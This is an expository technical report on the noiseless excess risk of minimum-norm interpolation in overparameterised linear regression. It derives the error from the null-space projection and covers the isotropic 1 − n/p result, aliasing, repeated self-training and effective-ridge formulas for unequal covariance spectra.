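# Noiseless Excess Risk in Overparameterised Ridgeless Regression

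## How can a model fit every noise-free label and still predict badly?

The noiseless excess risk of a regression model is the error it makes on new inputs after training on labels that contain no random error. When the model has more coefficients than training examples, fitting every label exactly does not determine the coefficients, so the model can still be badly wrong away from the training points.

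Linear regression predicts a number y, the label, from a list x of p measurements, the features. Its prediction is the weighted sum xᵀb, where b is the vector of coefficients. The labels follow a rule of the same form, y = xᵀβ + ε, where β is the true coefficient vector and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training uses n examples. The model is overparameterised when p > n, and the ratio γ = p/n measures by how much.

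Theorists began studying this regime in earnest around 2018, because neural networks often reach zero training error and still predict well, contrary to what textbooks had taught. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) quote a textbook that calls interpolating fits (fits that pass through every training point) "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The usual reason for this warning is that a model that fits every label also fits the random errors in the labels. Bartlett and colleagues accordingly assume that some noise is always present and ask when fitting it does no harm. When σ² = 0, there is no noise to fit, so any remaining error must have another cause.

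### Measuring the error

Suppose each feature has mean zero. The covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_p are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue s_i is the variance of the inputs along v_i. The list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the covariance spectrum. The component of the true coefficient vector β along v_i is β_i = v_iᵀβ.

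The excess risk of a coefficient vector b is the expected squared difference, on a new input x₀, between its prediction and that of the best linear predictor:

R(b) = E[(x₀ᵀb − x₀ᵀβ)²] = (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β) = Σ_i s_i (b_i − β_i)².

Bartlett and colleagues define excess risk as the expected squared error of b on a new label minus that of β. The two definitions agree because the residual y − xᵀβ of the best linear predictor is uncorrelated with x, so the cross term in the expanded square is zero. Noise in the new label therefore does not add to the excess risk. *Task Shift* (2025), which studies noiseless regression with Gaussian features and far more features than samples, uses the same definition and defines an estimator as consistent when its excess risk tends to zero.

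The last form of the formula matters most later. An error in a coefficient adds to the excess risk in proportion to the variance of the inputs in that direction, so even a large error in b adds almost nothing along a direction in which the inputs barely vary.

Setting b = 0 gives the null risk, βᵀΣβ = Σ_i s_i β_i². This is the excess risk of always predicting zero, and it equals the variance of the signal xᵀβ. It serves as a baseline, since a model whose excess risk is close to the null risk predicts about as poorly as one that ignores the training data.

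### Which of the exact fits?

A linear model with coefficient vector b fits the data exactly when Xb = y, where X is the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs and y is the vector of labels. This is a system of n equations in p unknowns. If p > n and the rows of X are linearly independent, it has infinitely many solutions. Adding any vector z with Xz = 0 to one solution gives another. These vectors z make up the null space of X, which has p − n dimensions. The linear combinations of the training inputs make up the row space, which has n dimensions. The two spaces are perpendicular, and every coefficient vector can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector from each.

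So one needs a rule for choosing. The most common choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution with the smallest Euclidean length:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

All solutions share the same row-space part, and a null-space part z adds ‖z‖² to the squared length. The shortest solution therefore has z = 0.

β̂ is also called the ridgeless estimator. Ridge regression minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where the penalty λ > 0 discourages large coefficients. Its solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix, and this approaches the formula above as λ shrinks to zero.

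Nobody has to ask for the shortest solution to get it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some coefficient vector and repeatedly steps downhill on the squared error:

β⁽ᵏ⁾ = β⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + tXᵀ(y − Xβ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues recall the short proof that gradient descent, started at zero, converges to β̂ if the step size t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Each step adds a combination of the rows of X, so the iterates stay in the row space. The step size guarantees convergence to a least-squares solution, and β̂ is the only such solution in the row space.

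The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) uses the same two facts to show that any start in the row space leads to the minimum-norm solution. A start with a null-space part keeps that part, because no step changes it. With a small ridge penalty λ, gradient descent ends within a distance of order λ of the minimum-norm solution from any start, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). The solution also depends on how the model is parameterised. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the case in which each coefficient is the square of a trained parameter. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) from a tiny positive start then favours the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of coefficients, which is generally not the minimum-norm solution.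 The link between gradient descent and Euclidean length in plain linear regression therefore does not automatically carry over to other models.

### All of the error is bias

Hold the training inputs X fixed and let only the label noise vary. The excess risk, averaged over that noise, then splits into two terms:

E[R(β̂) | X] = ‖E[β̂ | X] − β‖²_Σ + Tr[Cov(β̂ | X)Σ],

where ‖u‖²_Σ means uᵀΣu. The first term is the bias, the error of the average fit. The second is the variance, the scatter of the fits around their average. To compute both, put y = Xβ + ε into the formula for β̂:

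β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The matrix Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects a vector onto the row space. Call the complementary projection, onto the null space, Π = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X. The average fit is then β − Πβ, which misses the truth by Πβ, and Hastie and colleagues state the result as a lemma:

bias = βᵀΠΣΠβ, variance = (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Here Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the covariance of the training sample and Σ̂⁺ its pseudoinverse, which inverts it on the row space and is zero elsewhere. The variance carries a factor σ². Without label noise it vanishes, the fit is exactly β − Πβ, and

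R(β̂) = βᵀΠΣΠβ.

This identity holds exactly for each training set, without assuming that n or p is large. The excess risk depends on how much of the true coefficient vector lies in directions where no training input has any component, and on how much new inputs vary along that part of the vector.

If p ≤ n and the columns of X are linearly independent, the null space of X contains only the zero vector, so Π = 0 and noise-free training recovers β exactly. When X has full rank, a correctly specified linear model therefore has noiseless error only if p > n.

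The bias in this formula arises even though the true β is among the candidate models and fits the training data perfectly, whereas textbook bias comes from a model too simple to express the truth. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) separates this "in-class" bias from misspecification bias, which arises when part of the signal depends on features missing from the model. Shrinking the ridge penalty to zero does not remove the in-class bias. Hastie and colleagues point out that infinitely many interpolators remain in the limit, and the rule picks one shorter than β. By the Pythagorean theorem, the gap in squared length is ‖β‖² − ‖β̂‖² = ‖Πβ‖².

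### The smallest case

Suppose there are two features and one training example, x = (1, 1). The true coefficients are β = (2, 0), so only the first feature matters and the label is 2. Any vector b with b₁ + b₂ = 2 fits this label exactly, and the shortest such vector is β̂ = (1, 1).

This gives 1 + 1 = 2 on the training example, which is exactly right, but 0 at the new input (1, −1), where the truth is 2. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), and the error arises because β̂ lacks the part of β in that space, which the projection formula gives as Πβ = (1, −1). If the two features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the excess risk is 1² + 1² = 2, half the null risk of 2² = 4 from predicting zero.

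Ridge regression sets both coefficients to 2/(2 + λ). This is 0.8 at λ = 0.5 and 0.995 at λ = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as λ goes to 0. Gradient descent from zero with step size 1/4 moves through (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.875, 0.875) towards the same limit, (1, 1). If it starts at (1, −1) instead, it ends at the true coefficients, (2, 0). If it starts at (−1, 1), it ends at (0, 2), which also fits the example perfectly but has an excess risk of 8, twice the null risk.

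The good start was luck, since nothing in the data favours it over the bad one. Every interpolator here has the form (1 + t, 1 − t), with excess risk 2(1 − t)². Choosing between t and −t by coin toss gives an average risk of 2 + 2t², compared with 2 for the minimum-norm solution, where t = 0. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) shows that, for large n and p, adding a random null-space component to the minimum-norm solution raises the expected error by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from it. This supports setting the unknown part to zero when one knows nothing about its sign, but it doesn't guarantee that zero is close to the truth.

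This error differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits noise in the labels. One remedy for overfitting is to measure the same inputs again and average out the noise. In the two-feature case, a thousand more observations at (1, 1) would change nothing, because each repeats the equation b₁ + b₂ = 2. A single observation at (1, −1), whose label is also 2, would remove the error, because the two equations together have only the solution (2, 0). The data contain no information about p − n directions, and the minimum-norm rule sets the estimate to zero along them.

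Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, distinguish two causes of poor prediction. One is overfitting noise. The other is what they call signal "bleeding", in which the minimum-norm solution spreads one feature's coefficient over others that look the same on the training inputs. That is how (2, 0) became (1, 1). The two features have equal values at the single training input, so the shortest fit splits the coefficient equally between them. Dar and colleagues similarly write β̂ as the sum of the minimum-norm fit to the clean labels and the minimum-norm fit to the noise alone. With noise-free data the second term is zero, so the whole error comes from the first.

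In their survey, Dar and colleagues average over the training inputs as well as the noise. The projection Π depends on the inputs, so part of the noise-free error counts as variance under their convention. Suppose the single training input in the example is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated, unit-variance features. The average fit is then (1, 0), whose squared distance from (2, 0) is 1, and the individual fits scatter around (1, 0) with variance 1. The expected risk is 2 under either convention, but all of it is bias if X is held fixed, and half of it is variance if X is averaged over. From here on, bias and variance are defined for fixed training inputs.

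Suppose the training example and the fit stay the same, but the first feature has variance s₁ and the second has variance s₂. The excess risk is then s₁ + s₂, and the null risk is 4s₁. If s₂ is much smaller than s₁, the exact fit removes about three quarters of the null risk. If s₂ is more than three times s₁, the exact fit predicts worse on average than a model that always predicts zero, even though every training label is correct.

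## How large is the error when every direction has the same variance?

In the simplest case, the features are isotropic, meaning they have the same variance in every direction. If that variance is 1, Σ is the identity matrix, and the noise-free excess risk βᵀΠΣΠβ reduces to ‖Πβ‖², the squared length of the part of β in the null space of X. The null risk reduces to ‖β‖². Any other common variance multiplies both risks by that variance, so their ratio does not change.

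The size of the error is now a question of geometry, since the minimum-norm fit recovers exactly the part of β inside the n-dimensional row space. If the inputs point in random directions, this part holds on average a share n/p of the squared length of β. The rest is the error:

E[R(β̂)] = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p).

### Why the recovered share is n/p

Suppose the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians. Then for any rotation U of the p-dimensional space, XU has the same distribution as X. Let P = I − Π be the projection onto the row space of X, so that β̂ = Pβ when the labels are clean. Replacing X by XU turns P into UᵀPU, so ‖Pβ‖² = βᵀPβ has the same distribution as (Uβ)ᵀP(Uβ). Since a rotation can carry β to any other vector of the same length, the average share of ‖β‖² that β̂ recovers does not depend on the direction of β.

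Hastie and colleagues use this freedom to compute the average. Choose U so that Uβ points along the i-th coordinate axis. Then E‖Pβ‖² = ‖β‖²E[P_ii], where P_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of P. This is true for every i from 1 to p, so one can average over i:

E‖Pβ‖² = ‖β‖² · (1/p) Σ_i E[P_ii] = ‖β‖² · E[Tr P]/p = ‖β‖² · n/p.

The last step holds because the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is n. By the Pythagorean theorem, the missing part of β has average squared length ‖β‖²(1 − n/p).

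This result does not require n or p to be large. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove a formula of this kind for Gaussian features at every finite n and p. Their formula also covers label noise and features missing from the model, and it reduces to ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) when neither is present. This matches the two-feature example above, where one training input left half of the null risk.

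The formula for the average risk holds without full rotational symmetry. Suppose the features are independent and share one continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero. Reversing the sign of one column of X leaves the distribution of X unchanged but reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries of P in the matching row and column, so those entries average to zero. Swapping columns shows that all diagonal entries have the same average, which must be n/p because P has trace n. Hence E[P] = (n/p)I, and the formula holds for every β. Hastie and colleagues drop the symmetry assumption as well, but their result is asymptotic. If the features are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of order slightly above four, the noise-free risk tends almost surely to ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) as n and p grow with p/n tending to γ > 1.

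"Almost surely" means that the limit describes single training sets and not just their average. At finite size, the recovered share varies between training sets, and for Gaussian features it follows a Beta distribution with parameters n/2 and (p − n)/2. With n = 100 and p = 200, its standard deviation is about 0.05, so about 95% of training sets leave between 40% and 60% of the null risk. Belkin and colleagues show that the recovered share differs from n/p by more than a fraction ε of n/p with probability at most 2exp(−nε²/12). With 10,000 samples, the probability that it differs by more than 10% of n/p is below 0.0005.

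### From zero to the null risk

With n = 100 training examples and isotropic features, the noiseless excess risk is 50% of the null risk (the risk of a predictor that ignores the labels) at p = 200, 75% at p = 400 and 90% at p = 1,000.

At p = n the fit recovers β exactly, and the error rises continuously from zero as p increases. With n = 100, the error is about 1% of the null risk at p = 101 and about 9% at p = 110. The curve has a kink at p = n, where it starts to rise by 1/n of the null risk per added feature. It then flattens as it approaches the null risk, which it never reaches.

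These figures compare separate problems. In each, the true coefficient vector has the same norm and the model contains every relevant feature. The section on double descent covers a different experiment, adding features to a model that lacked part of the signal.

If p is fixed, the risk falls linearly as n grows, with each new example removing 1/p of the null risk. With 1,000 features, the last hundred examples before n = 1,000 therefore reduce the risk as much as the first hundred. Each example adds an equation in a direction that the others left undetermined, so the returns don't diminish as they do when averaging out noise.

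Physicists knew this line well before the recent interest in interpolation. In their 1990 conference paper *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz analysed a linear unit that learns to imitate a "teacher" unit of the same form from inputs with random entries of +1 and −1. After unlimited training, the error as a share of the null risk is 1 − n/p for n below p and zero for n above it. They also found that the time gradient descent takes to approach this limit is proportional to 1/(1 − √(n/p))². This factor is about 12 at p = 2n and about 460 at p = 1.1n. At p = n, the error falls only as one over the square root of the training time. The exact solution therefore recovers the teacher perfectly at p = n, but a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of it.

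Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, called the directions that the data do not reach the "frozen subspace". In their formula, the error in each direction that the data do reach decays exponentially with training time, while label noise adds a term that grows. Without noise, the test error therefore never rises during training, and stopping early does not help. Krogh and Hertz found that a random start multiplies the final error by 1 + w², where w² is the variance of the starting weights divided by that of the true weights. If the two variances are equal, the error doubles, and when n is less than p/2 the result is worse than predicting zero.

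### Noise has the opposite trend

Label noise adds the variance term from the previous section, which for isotropic features equals σ²Tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]. The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is one over the squared distance from the i-th training input to the span of the other n − 1 inputs. This distance is measured in the p − n + 1 dimensions that the other inputs leave free. For Gaussian features its square therefore has a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and Belkin and colleagues use the fact that the reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1). Adding up the n entries gives

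variance = σ²n/(p − n − 1), for p ≥ n + 2,

which tends to σ²/(γ − 1) in the limit. At p = n and p = n + 1 the average is infinite.

The infinity comes from inputs that nearly lie in the span of the others. To fit the independent error in such an input's label, the model needs a very large coefficient along the direction of the small part of the input outside that span. Noiseless labels never require this, because the true β fits them all. The shortest fit therefore cannot be longer than β, and for isotropic features the error ‖Πβ‖² cannot exceed the null risk on any training set. The table gives both terms for n = 100, computed from the finite-sample formulas, and its last column adds them for a signal with ‖β‖² = 5σ².

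| Features p | Noise-free risk, share of null risk | Noise term, in units of σ² | Total at ‖β‖² = 5σ², share of null risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 9% | 11.1 | 231% |
| 150 | 33% | 2.04 | 74% |
| 200 | 50% | 1.01 | 70% |
| 400 | 75% | 0.33 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.11 | 92% |

Whether the interpolator beats the constant prediction of zero depends on the signal-to-noise ratio SNR = ‖β‖²/σ². In the limit, the total risk is below the null risk when

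‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) < ‖β‖², that is, when SNR > γ/(γ − 1).

Hastie and colleagues show that if the SNR is at most 1, the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every γ > 1, and its risk falls towards the null risk as γ grows. If the SNR is larger than 1, the interpolator is better than predicting zero once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1). Its risk reaches a minimum at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1), then rises towards the null risk. At an SNR of 5, the threshold is 1.25 and the minimum is near 1.8, where the risk is still 69% of the null risk.

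As the noise shrinks, both the threshold and the minimum move towards γ = 1. At an SNR of 100, the minimum is at γ = 1.11, with a risk of 19% of the null risk. With no noise, the interpolator beats the zero prediction at every finite γ, but every feature beyond the n-th increases its risk. In correctly specified isotropic problems, extra features help only by reducing the error from noise.

### Where the lost signal goes

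Hastie and colleagues show that the squared length of the fitted vector tends to ‖β‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), so without noise it is only n/p of ‖β‖². This is the same share as before, since β̂ = Pβ.

Shortening alone does not account for the whole error, however. The average fit is E[P]β = (n/p)β, which points in the right direction but is too short. At p = 4n, each coefficient keeps on average a quarter of its value, and a shortfall of three quarters contributes (3/4)² = 9/16 of the null risk. The remaining 3/16 comes from stray coefficients that differ from one training set to the next. In general,

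(1 − n/p)² + (n/p)(1 − n/p) = 1 − n/p.

Muthukumar and colleagues explain both parts with an example from signal processing, where we can identify exactly which features are indistinguishable on the training data. The n training inputs are equally spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, at x = 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. Feature k is the complex wave e^{2πikx}, for k = 0, …, p − 1, where p is a multiple of n. Averaged over the whole interval, these waves are uncorrelated and have equal size, so they are isotropic. Waves k and k + n differ by the factor e^{2πinx}, which equals 1 at every training input. The features therefore fall into n groups of p/n waves each, and waves in the same group, called aliases, have the same value at every training input.

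Suppose the true function is the constant 1, which is wave 0. The labels are then all 1, and wave 0 and its p/n − 1 aliases fit them equally well. Any combination of these waves whose coefficients add up to 1 fits the labels exactly. The sum of squared coefficients is smallest when all are equal, so the minimum-norm rule gives each wave the coefficient n/p.

With n = 10 and p = 40, the fitted function is the average of waves 0, 10, 20 and 30. At the ten training inputs, all four waves equal 1, so the prediction is correctly 1. Halfway between adjacent training inputs, they equal 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the prediction is 0. The fitted function therefore has a spike at each training input.

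Muthukumar and colleagues call the fraction of the true coefficient that remains the "survival factor" and the size of the coefficients on the false aliases the "contamination". Here the survival factor is n/p = 1/4, so the estimate of the true coefficient is too small by 3/4, which adds 9/16 to the squared error. The three false aliases have coefficients of 1/4 each, which add another 3/16. The total is 3/4, the same as for random Gaussian features at p = 4n.

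The minimum-norm rule divides noise in the same way. If the labels are pure noise and the model has only the first n waves, the fitted coefficients have a total expected squared size of σ². With p waves, each coefficient spreads over p/n aliases, and the total drops to σ²n/p. This is how extra features make noise harmless. The rule acts on the labels as a whole, so it dilutes signal and noise alike. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore describe the absorption of label energy as generic, useful when the energy is noise and harmful when it is signal.

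The regular grid differs from random inputs in that its error depends on the direction of β. A signal equal to wave 0 minus wave n is zero at every training input, so the fit is zero and the error equals the null risk. If the signal is the row of spikes, the fit recovers it exactly. Random isotropic inputs have no fixed aliases, and every β of a given length has the same expected error.

Sparsity does not reduce this error. Muthukumar and colleagues simulated 5,000 Gaussian samples with 30,000 features, of which only the first 500 had non-zero coefficients. The fitted coefficients on those 500 were much too small, and small false ones appeared across the rest. By the formula, the 500 true coefficients keep on average one sixth of their size, and the noise-free error is 83% of the null risk, the same as if all 30,000 features mattered. Muthukumar and colleagues argue more broadly that the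 rule recovers the signal only if some features start with more weight than their aliases, which an uneven spectrum provides.

*Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules* (2025) finds that, with isotropic features and no noise, the risk of even the best linear rule rises to the worst-case excess risk as the dimension grows.

### Fitting the model's own predictions

Practitioners sometimes train a model on labels that an earlier version of it produced, a procedure called self-training. Its effect on the noise-free error follows from the same projection argument. Suppose the first fit uses n clean labels and gives β̂₁ = P₁β. For the second fit, draw n fresh inputs, label them with the predictions of β̂₁, and take the minimum-norm interpolator again. The new labels are an exact linear function of the new inputs, so β̂₂ = P₂β̂₁ = P₂P₁β, where P₂ projects onto the row space of the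 fresh inputs. After t fits,

β̂_t = P_t ⋯ P₂P₁β.

Reusing the old inputs would change nothing, because projecting twice onto the same space is the same as projecting once. Each fresh set of inputs has a new null space, and projecting onto it removes another part of the vector.

The projections are independent and each averages (n/p)I, so E[β̂_t] = (n/p)^t β. Each projection also keeps a share n/p of the squared length it receives, and hence E‖β̂_t‖² = (n/p)^t‖β‖². Expanding the square gives

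E‖β − β̂_t‖² = ‖β‖²[1 − 2(n/p)^t + (n/p)^t] = ‖β‖²(1 − (n/p)^t).

At p = 2n the error is 50% of the null risk after the first fit, 75% after the second and 97% after the fifth. With milder overparameterisation the error grows more slowly, but it still grows. At n/p = 0.9 it is 10% of the null risk after the first fit and 65% after the tenth.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study this procedure with noisy first labels and call the loss "signal forgetting". They begin with a spectrum in which one direction has higher variance, and their theorem for this case gives a recursion for the systematic and stochastic parts of the risk over successive fits. If that variance equals the others and the label noise is zero, the recursion can be solved by hand. After t fits the systematic part is ‖β‖²(1 − (n/p)^t)² and the stochastic part is ‖β‖²(n/p)^t(1 − (n/p)^t). Their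 sum is ‖β‖²(1 − (n/p)^t), which agrees with the projection argument.

An appendix of the paper gives a simpler isotropic formula that omits the stochastic part of the signal error. For a single noise-free fit at p = 2n, this formula gives 25% of the null risk, but Hastie and colleagues proved that the limit is 50%. The recursion in the one-direction theorem is the version to use.

The error has a random part even though the labels contain no noise. Wu and colleagues extend an earlier description of the minimum-norm fit to the case σ² = 0. In high dimensions, the fit has nearly the same error and length as a shrunken, noisy measurement of β. For isotropic features, this measurement is (n/p)(β + z), where z is a random Gaussian vector with average squared length (γ − 1)‖β‖². At p = 4n, the squared length of z is on average three times that of β. The vector z represents the parts of β that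 random aliasing assigns to the wrong coefficients.

Noise in the original labels gives refitting something to remove. The recursion then has the solution

‖β‖²(1 − (n/p)^t) + (n/p)^(t−1) σ²/(γ − 1).

Each refit shrinks the gap between the current risk and the null risk to n/p of its previous size, whether the current risk is above or below the null risk. With isotropic features, refitting therefore improves the model only if the first fit was worse than predicting zero, which happens when SNR < γ/(γ − 1). The appendix's condition, SNR < γ(γ − 1), carries over the missing term and is too loose when γ > 2. For example, γ = 4 and an SNR of 5 satisfy the appendix's condition, but refitting raises the risk from 82% to 95% of the null risk.

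Mixing fresh real data with the model's outputs can prevent this decline, as *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) shows for overparameterised linear regression, including the minimum-norm interpolator. Forgetting also affects any later step that relies on the generated labels. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a procedure that selects features by how each one relates to labels generated by a minimum-norm interpolator. In the isotropic case, the average strength of this relation for feature j at generation t is β_j(n/p)^t, so the relevant features become steadily harder to tell from the irrelevant ones.

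Forgetting is this fast because every direction has the same variance. In the one-direction model of Wu and colleagues at p = 2n, each fit retains on average 25/26 of the coefficient along a direction with 25 times the variance of the others, compared with half along any other direction.

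## How does the spread of the covariance spectrum change the error?

When the features have unequal variances, the minimum-norm fit retains more of the signal along high-variance directions than along low-variance ones. To a good approximation, the fit retains on average the share

ℓ_i = s_i/(s_i + κ)

of the coefficient β_i, where s_i is the variance of the inputs along direction i. The positive number κ, called the effective ridge, is the same for every direction. In the example that closed the last section, κ is close to 1, which gives the fractions 25/26 and 1/2.

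A direction keeps 91% of its coefficient if its variance is ten times the effective ridge κ, and 9% if its variance is a tenth of κ. So κ acts as a soft threshold. The noiseless error depends on where this threshold falls in the spectrum and whether the signal lies above or below it.

### Where the retained share comes from

The isotropic argument used the average of P, the projection onto the row space of X, and the same route works here. Write the features in the eigenbasis of Σ, so that column i of X is √s_i z_i, and suppose that the entries of every z_i are independent standard Gaussians. Let K = XXᵀ, an n × n matrix. Reversing the sign of one column shows, as before, that the off-diagonal entries of P average to zero. The share of β_i that survives on average is therefore the mean of the diagonal entry

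P_ii = s_i z_iᵀK⁻¹z_i.

To see how this entry depends on s_i, take feature i out of K. What remains is K₋ᵢ = K − s_i z_i z_iᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of rank one, turns the entry into

P_ii = s_i q_i/(1 + s_i q_i), with q_i = z_iᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹z_i.

The vector z_i is independent of K₋ᵢ, so q_i is close to the trace of K₋ᵢ⁻¹ when n is large. Removing one feature out of many barely changes this trace, so all the q_i are close to one common number. If we call that number 1/κ, then P_ii ≈ s_i/(s_i + κ).

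Since the trace of P is n, adding up the diagonal entries fixes κ:

Σ_i s_i/(s_i + κ) = n.

As κ rises from zero to infinity, the left side falls from p to zero, so for p > n there is exactly one solution. Each of the p terms on the left can be read as one direction's share of the row space's n dimensions. The share lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the direction's variance. With isotropic features of variance 1, every share is n/p and κ = γ − 1.

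With unlimited noise-free data, ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies the coefficient along direction i by s_i/(s_i + λ). The ridgeless fit to n examples has no penalty, but on average it shrinks each coefficient as if the penalty were κ, which is why κ is called the "effective ridge".

Unequal shares also make weak directions fade much faster than strong ones when a model is repeatedly trained on its own predictions, because after t fits, each on fresh inputs, a coefficient keeps on average the share ℓ_i^t. This can help when the first fit is noisy. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) train a "student" interpolator on m fresh inputs labelled by a "teacher" interpolator with the same features and training rule. For power-law spectra, they find the values of m at which the student predicts better than its teacher. If m is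 too small, the student loses too much signal, and if m is too large, it reproduces the teacher's noise.

### The general risk formula

The retained shares describe the average fit, but the risk also includes the scatter of individual fits around that average. Hastie and colleagues give a formula that covers both.

They assume that each input has the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent entries with mean zero, variance one and bounded moments of every order. They also assume that, for some constant M, all eigenvalues of Σ lie between 1/M and M, and p/n lies between 1 + 1/M and M. Without label noise, the excess risk equals the bias. Theorem 2 of their paper shows that, at finite n and p, for any D > 0 there is a constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − Cn^(−D), the bias differs from its predicted value by at most C‖β‖²/n^(1/7).

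The predicted value depends on a number c₀ that solves

1 − 1/γ = (1/p) Σ_i 1/(1 + c₀γs_i),

and it equals

[1 + γc₀ · Σ_i s_i²/(1 + c₀γs_i)² ÷ Σ_i s_i/(1 + c₀γs_i)²] × Σ_i s_iβ_i²/(1 + c₀γs_i)².

Theorem 3 gives the corresponding limit. It requires the entries of z to be identically distributed, but with only a finite moment of order slightly above four. If p/n tends to γ and the distribution of the eigenvalues converges both unweighted and with weights β_i², then the bias divided by ‖β‖² converges almost surely to its predicted limit.

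The formula becomes much easier to read with κ = 1/(c₀γ). Then 1/(1 + c₀γs_i) = κ/(s_i + κ) = 1 − ℓ_i. The equation for c₀ becomes Σ_i (1 − ℓ_i) = p − n, which is the budget equation again. The last sum becomes

U = Σ_i s_iβ_i² (κ/(s_i + κ))²,

the unlearned signal. In the bracket, the factor γc₀ = 1/κ combines with the ratio of sums to give

1 + Σ_i ℓ_i² ÷ Σ_i ℓ_i(1 − ℓ_i).

Since the ℓ_i add up to n, the denominator is n − Σ_i ℓ_i², and the bracket equals n/(n − Σ_i ℓ_i²). The noiseless excess risk is therefore

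R ≈ U × A, where A = 1/(1 − (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i²).

For isotropic features, U = ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ)² and the amplification factor is A = γ/(γ − 1), so their product is ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ), as before.

The paper has two misprints that may confuse readers checking this section against it. Its general variance formula omits a factor of c₀ that appears in its formula for the latent-space model, a special case. With that factor, the variance is σ²(A − 1). The paper also gives c₀ = γ(γ − 1) for isotropic features, but the defining equation gives c₀ = 1/(γ(γ − 1)).

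Hastie and colleagues trace the formula back to Dicker (2016), who computed the limiting risk of ridge regression for isotropic Gaussian features, and Dobriban and Wager (2018), who extended the analysis to general covariances. After an early version of the paper by Hastie and colleagues, Wu and Xu (2020) and Richards and colleagues (2020) covered signals aligned with the spectrum. Richards and colleagues draw β at random, with a covariance that is a function of Σ. Wu and Xu assume that the eigenvalues and the squared coefficients have a joint limiting distribution. The later theorem of Hastie and colleagues requires only the two separate limits, and its finite-sample version requires none.

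### Why the missing signal counts more than once

The unlearned signal U is the squared error of the average fit, which misses a fraction 1 − ℓ_i of each β_i. The amplification factor is harder to explain, because the labels contain no noise to amplify.

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, explain it through a simpler problem that has the same predicted risk. In the simpler problem, one observes each signal component √s_i β_i once, with added Gaussian noise of variance ω²/n, and then estimates β_i by ridge regression with penalty κ. The expected error along direction i is

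s_iβ_i²(1 − ℓ_i)² + (ω²/n)ℓ_i².

The noise level of this substitute problem is ω² = σ² + R, the label noise plus the excess risk itself. With clean labels, ω² = R, and adding up the directions gives an equation with R on both sides:

R = U + R · (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i².

Its solution is R = U × A. In effect, the signal that the fit misses acts as label noise in every direction, which causes further error that again acts as noise. With v = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i², the total error is U(1 + v + v² + …) = U/(1 − v).

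Cheng and Montanari point out that multiplying the labels by Xᵀ/n and treating the gap between the sample covariance and the true covariance as noise gives the wrong noise level. They add that this approach does not explain why the noise should be equally strong in all directions or why a penalty of κ should appear.

The factor A multiplies both the unlearned signal U and the variance σ² of the label noise. In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) write the expected squared error on a new, noisy label as a single fraction, which equals (U + σ²) × A in this report's notation. Subtracting the σ² that no predictor can avoid leaves an excess risk of U × A + σ²(A − 1).

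By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ_i ℓ_i² is at least n²/p, so the amplification A is at least γ/(γ − 1), with equality for isotropic features. Equal variances therefore produce the least amplification for given n and p, though they can leave much of the signal unlearned. A is very large when nearly every ℓ_i is close to 0 or 1. This happens when the spectrum has about n strong directions followed by a steep drop, which is what causes noise-free double descent.

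Eigenvalues near κ can matter more for the factor A than all the others. For the spectrum s_i = 1/i with 200 samples and 20,000 features, *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) finds that the noise part of the risk, which depends on the spectrum only through v, responds almost entirely to eigenvalues within a constant factor of κ. However, thousands of weak directions with the same variance can affect A because there are so many of them, even if each variance is well below κ.

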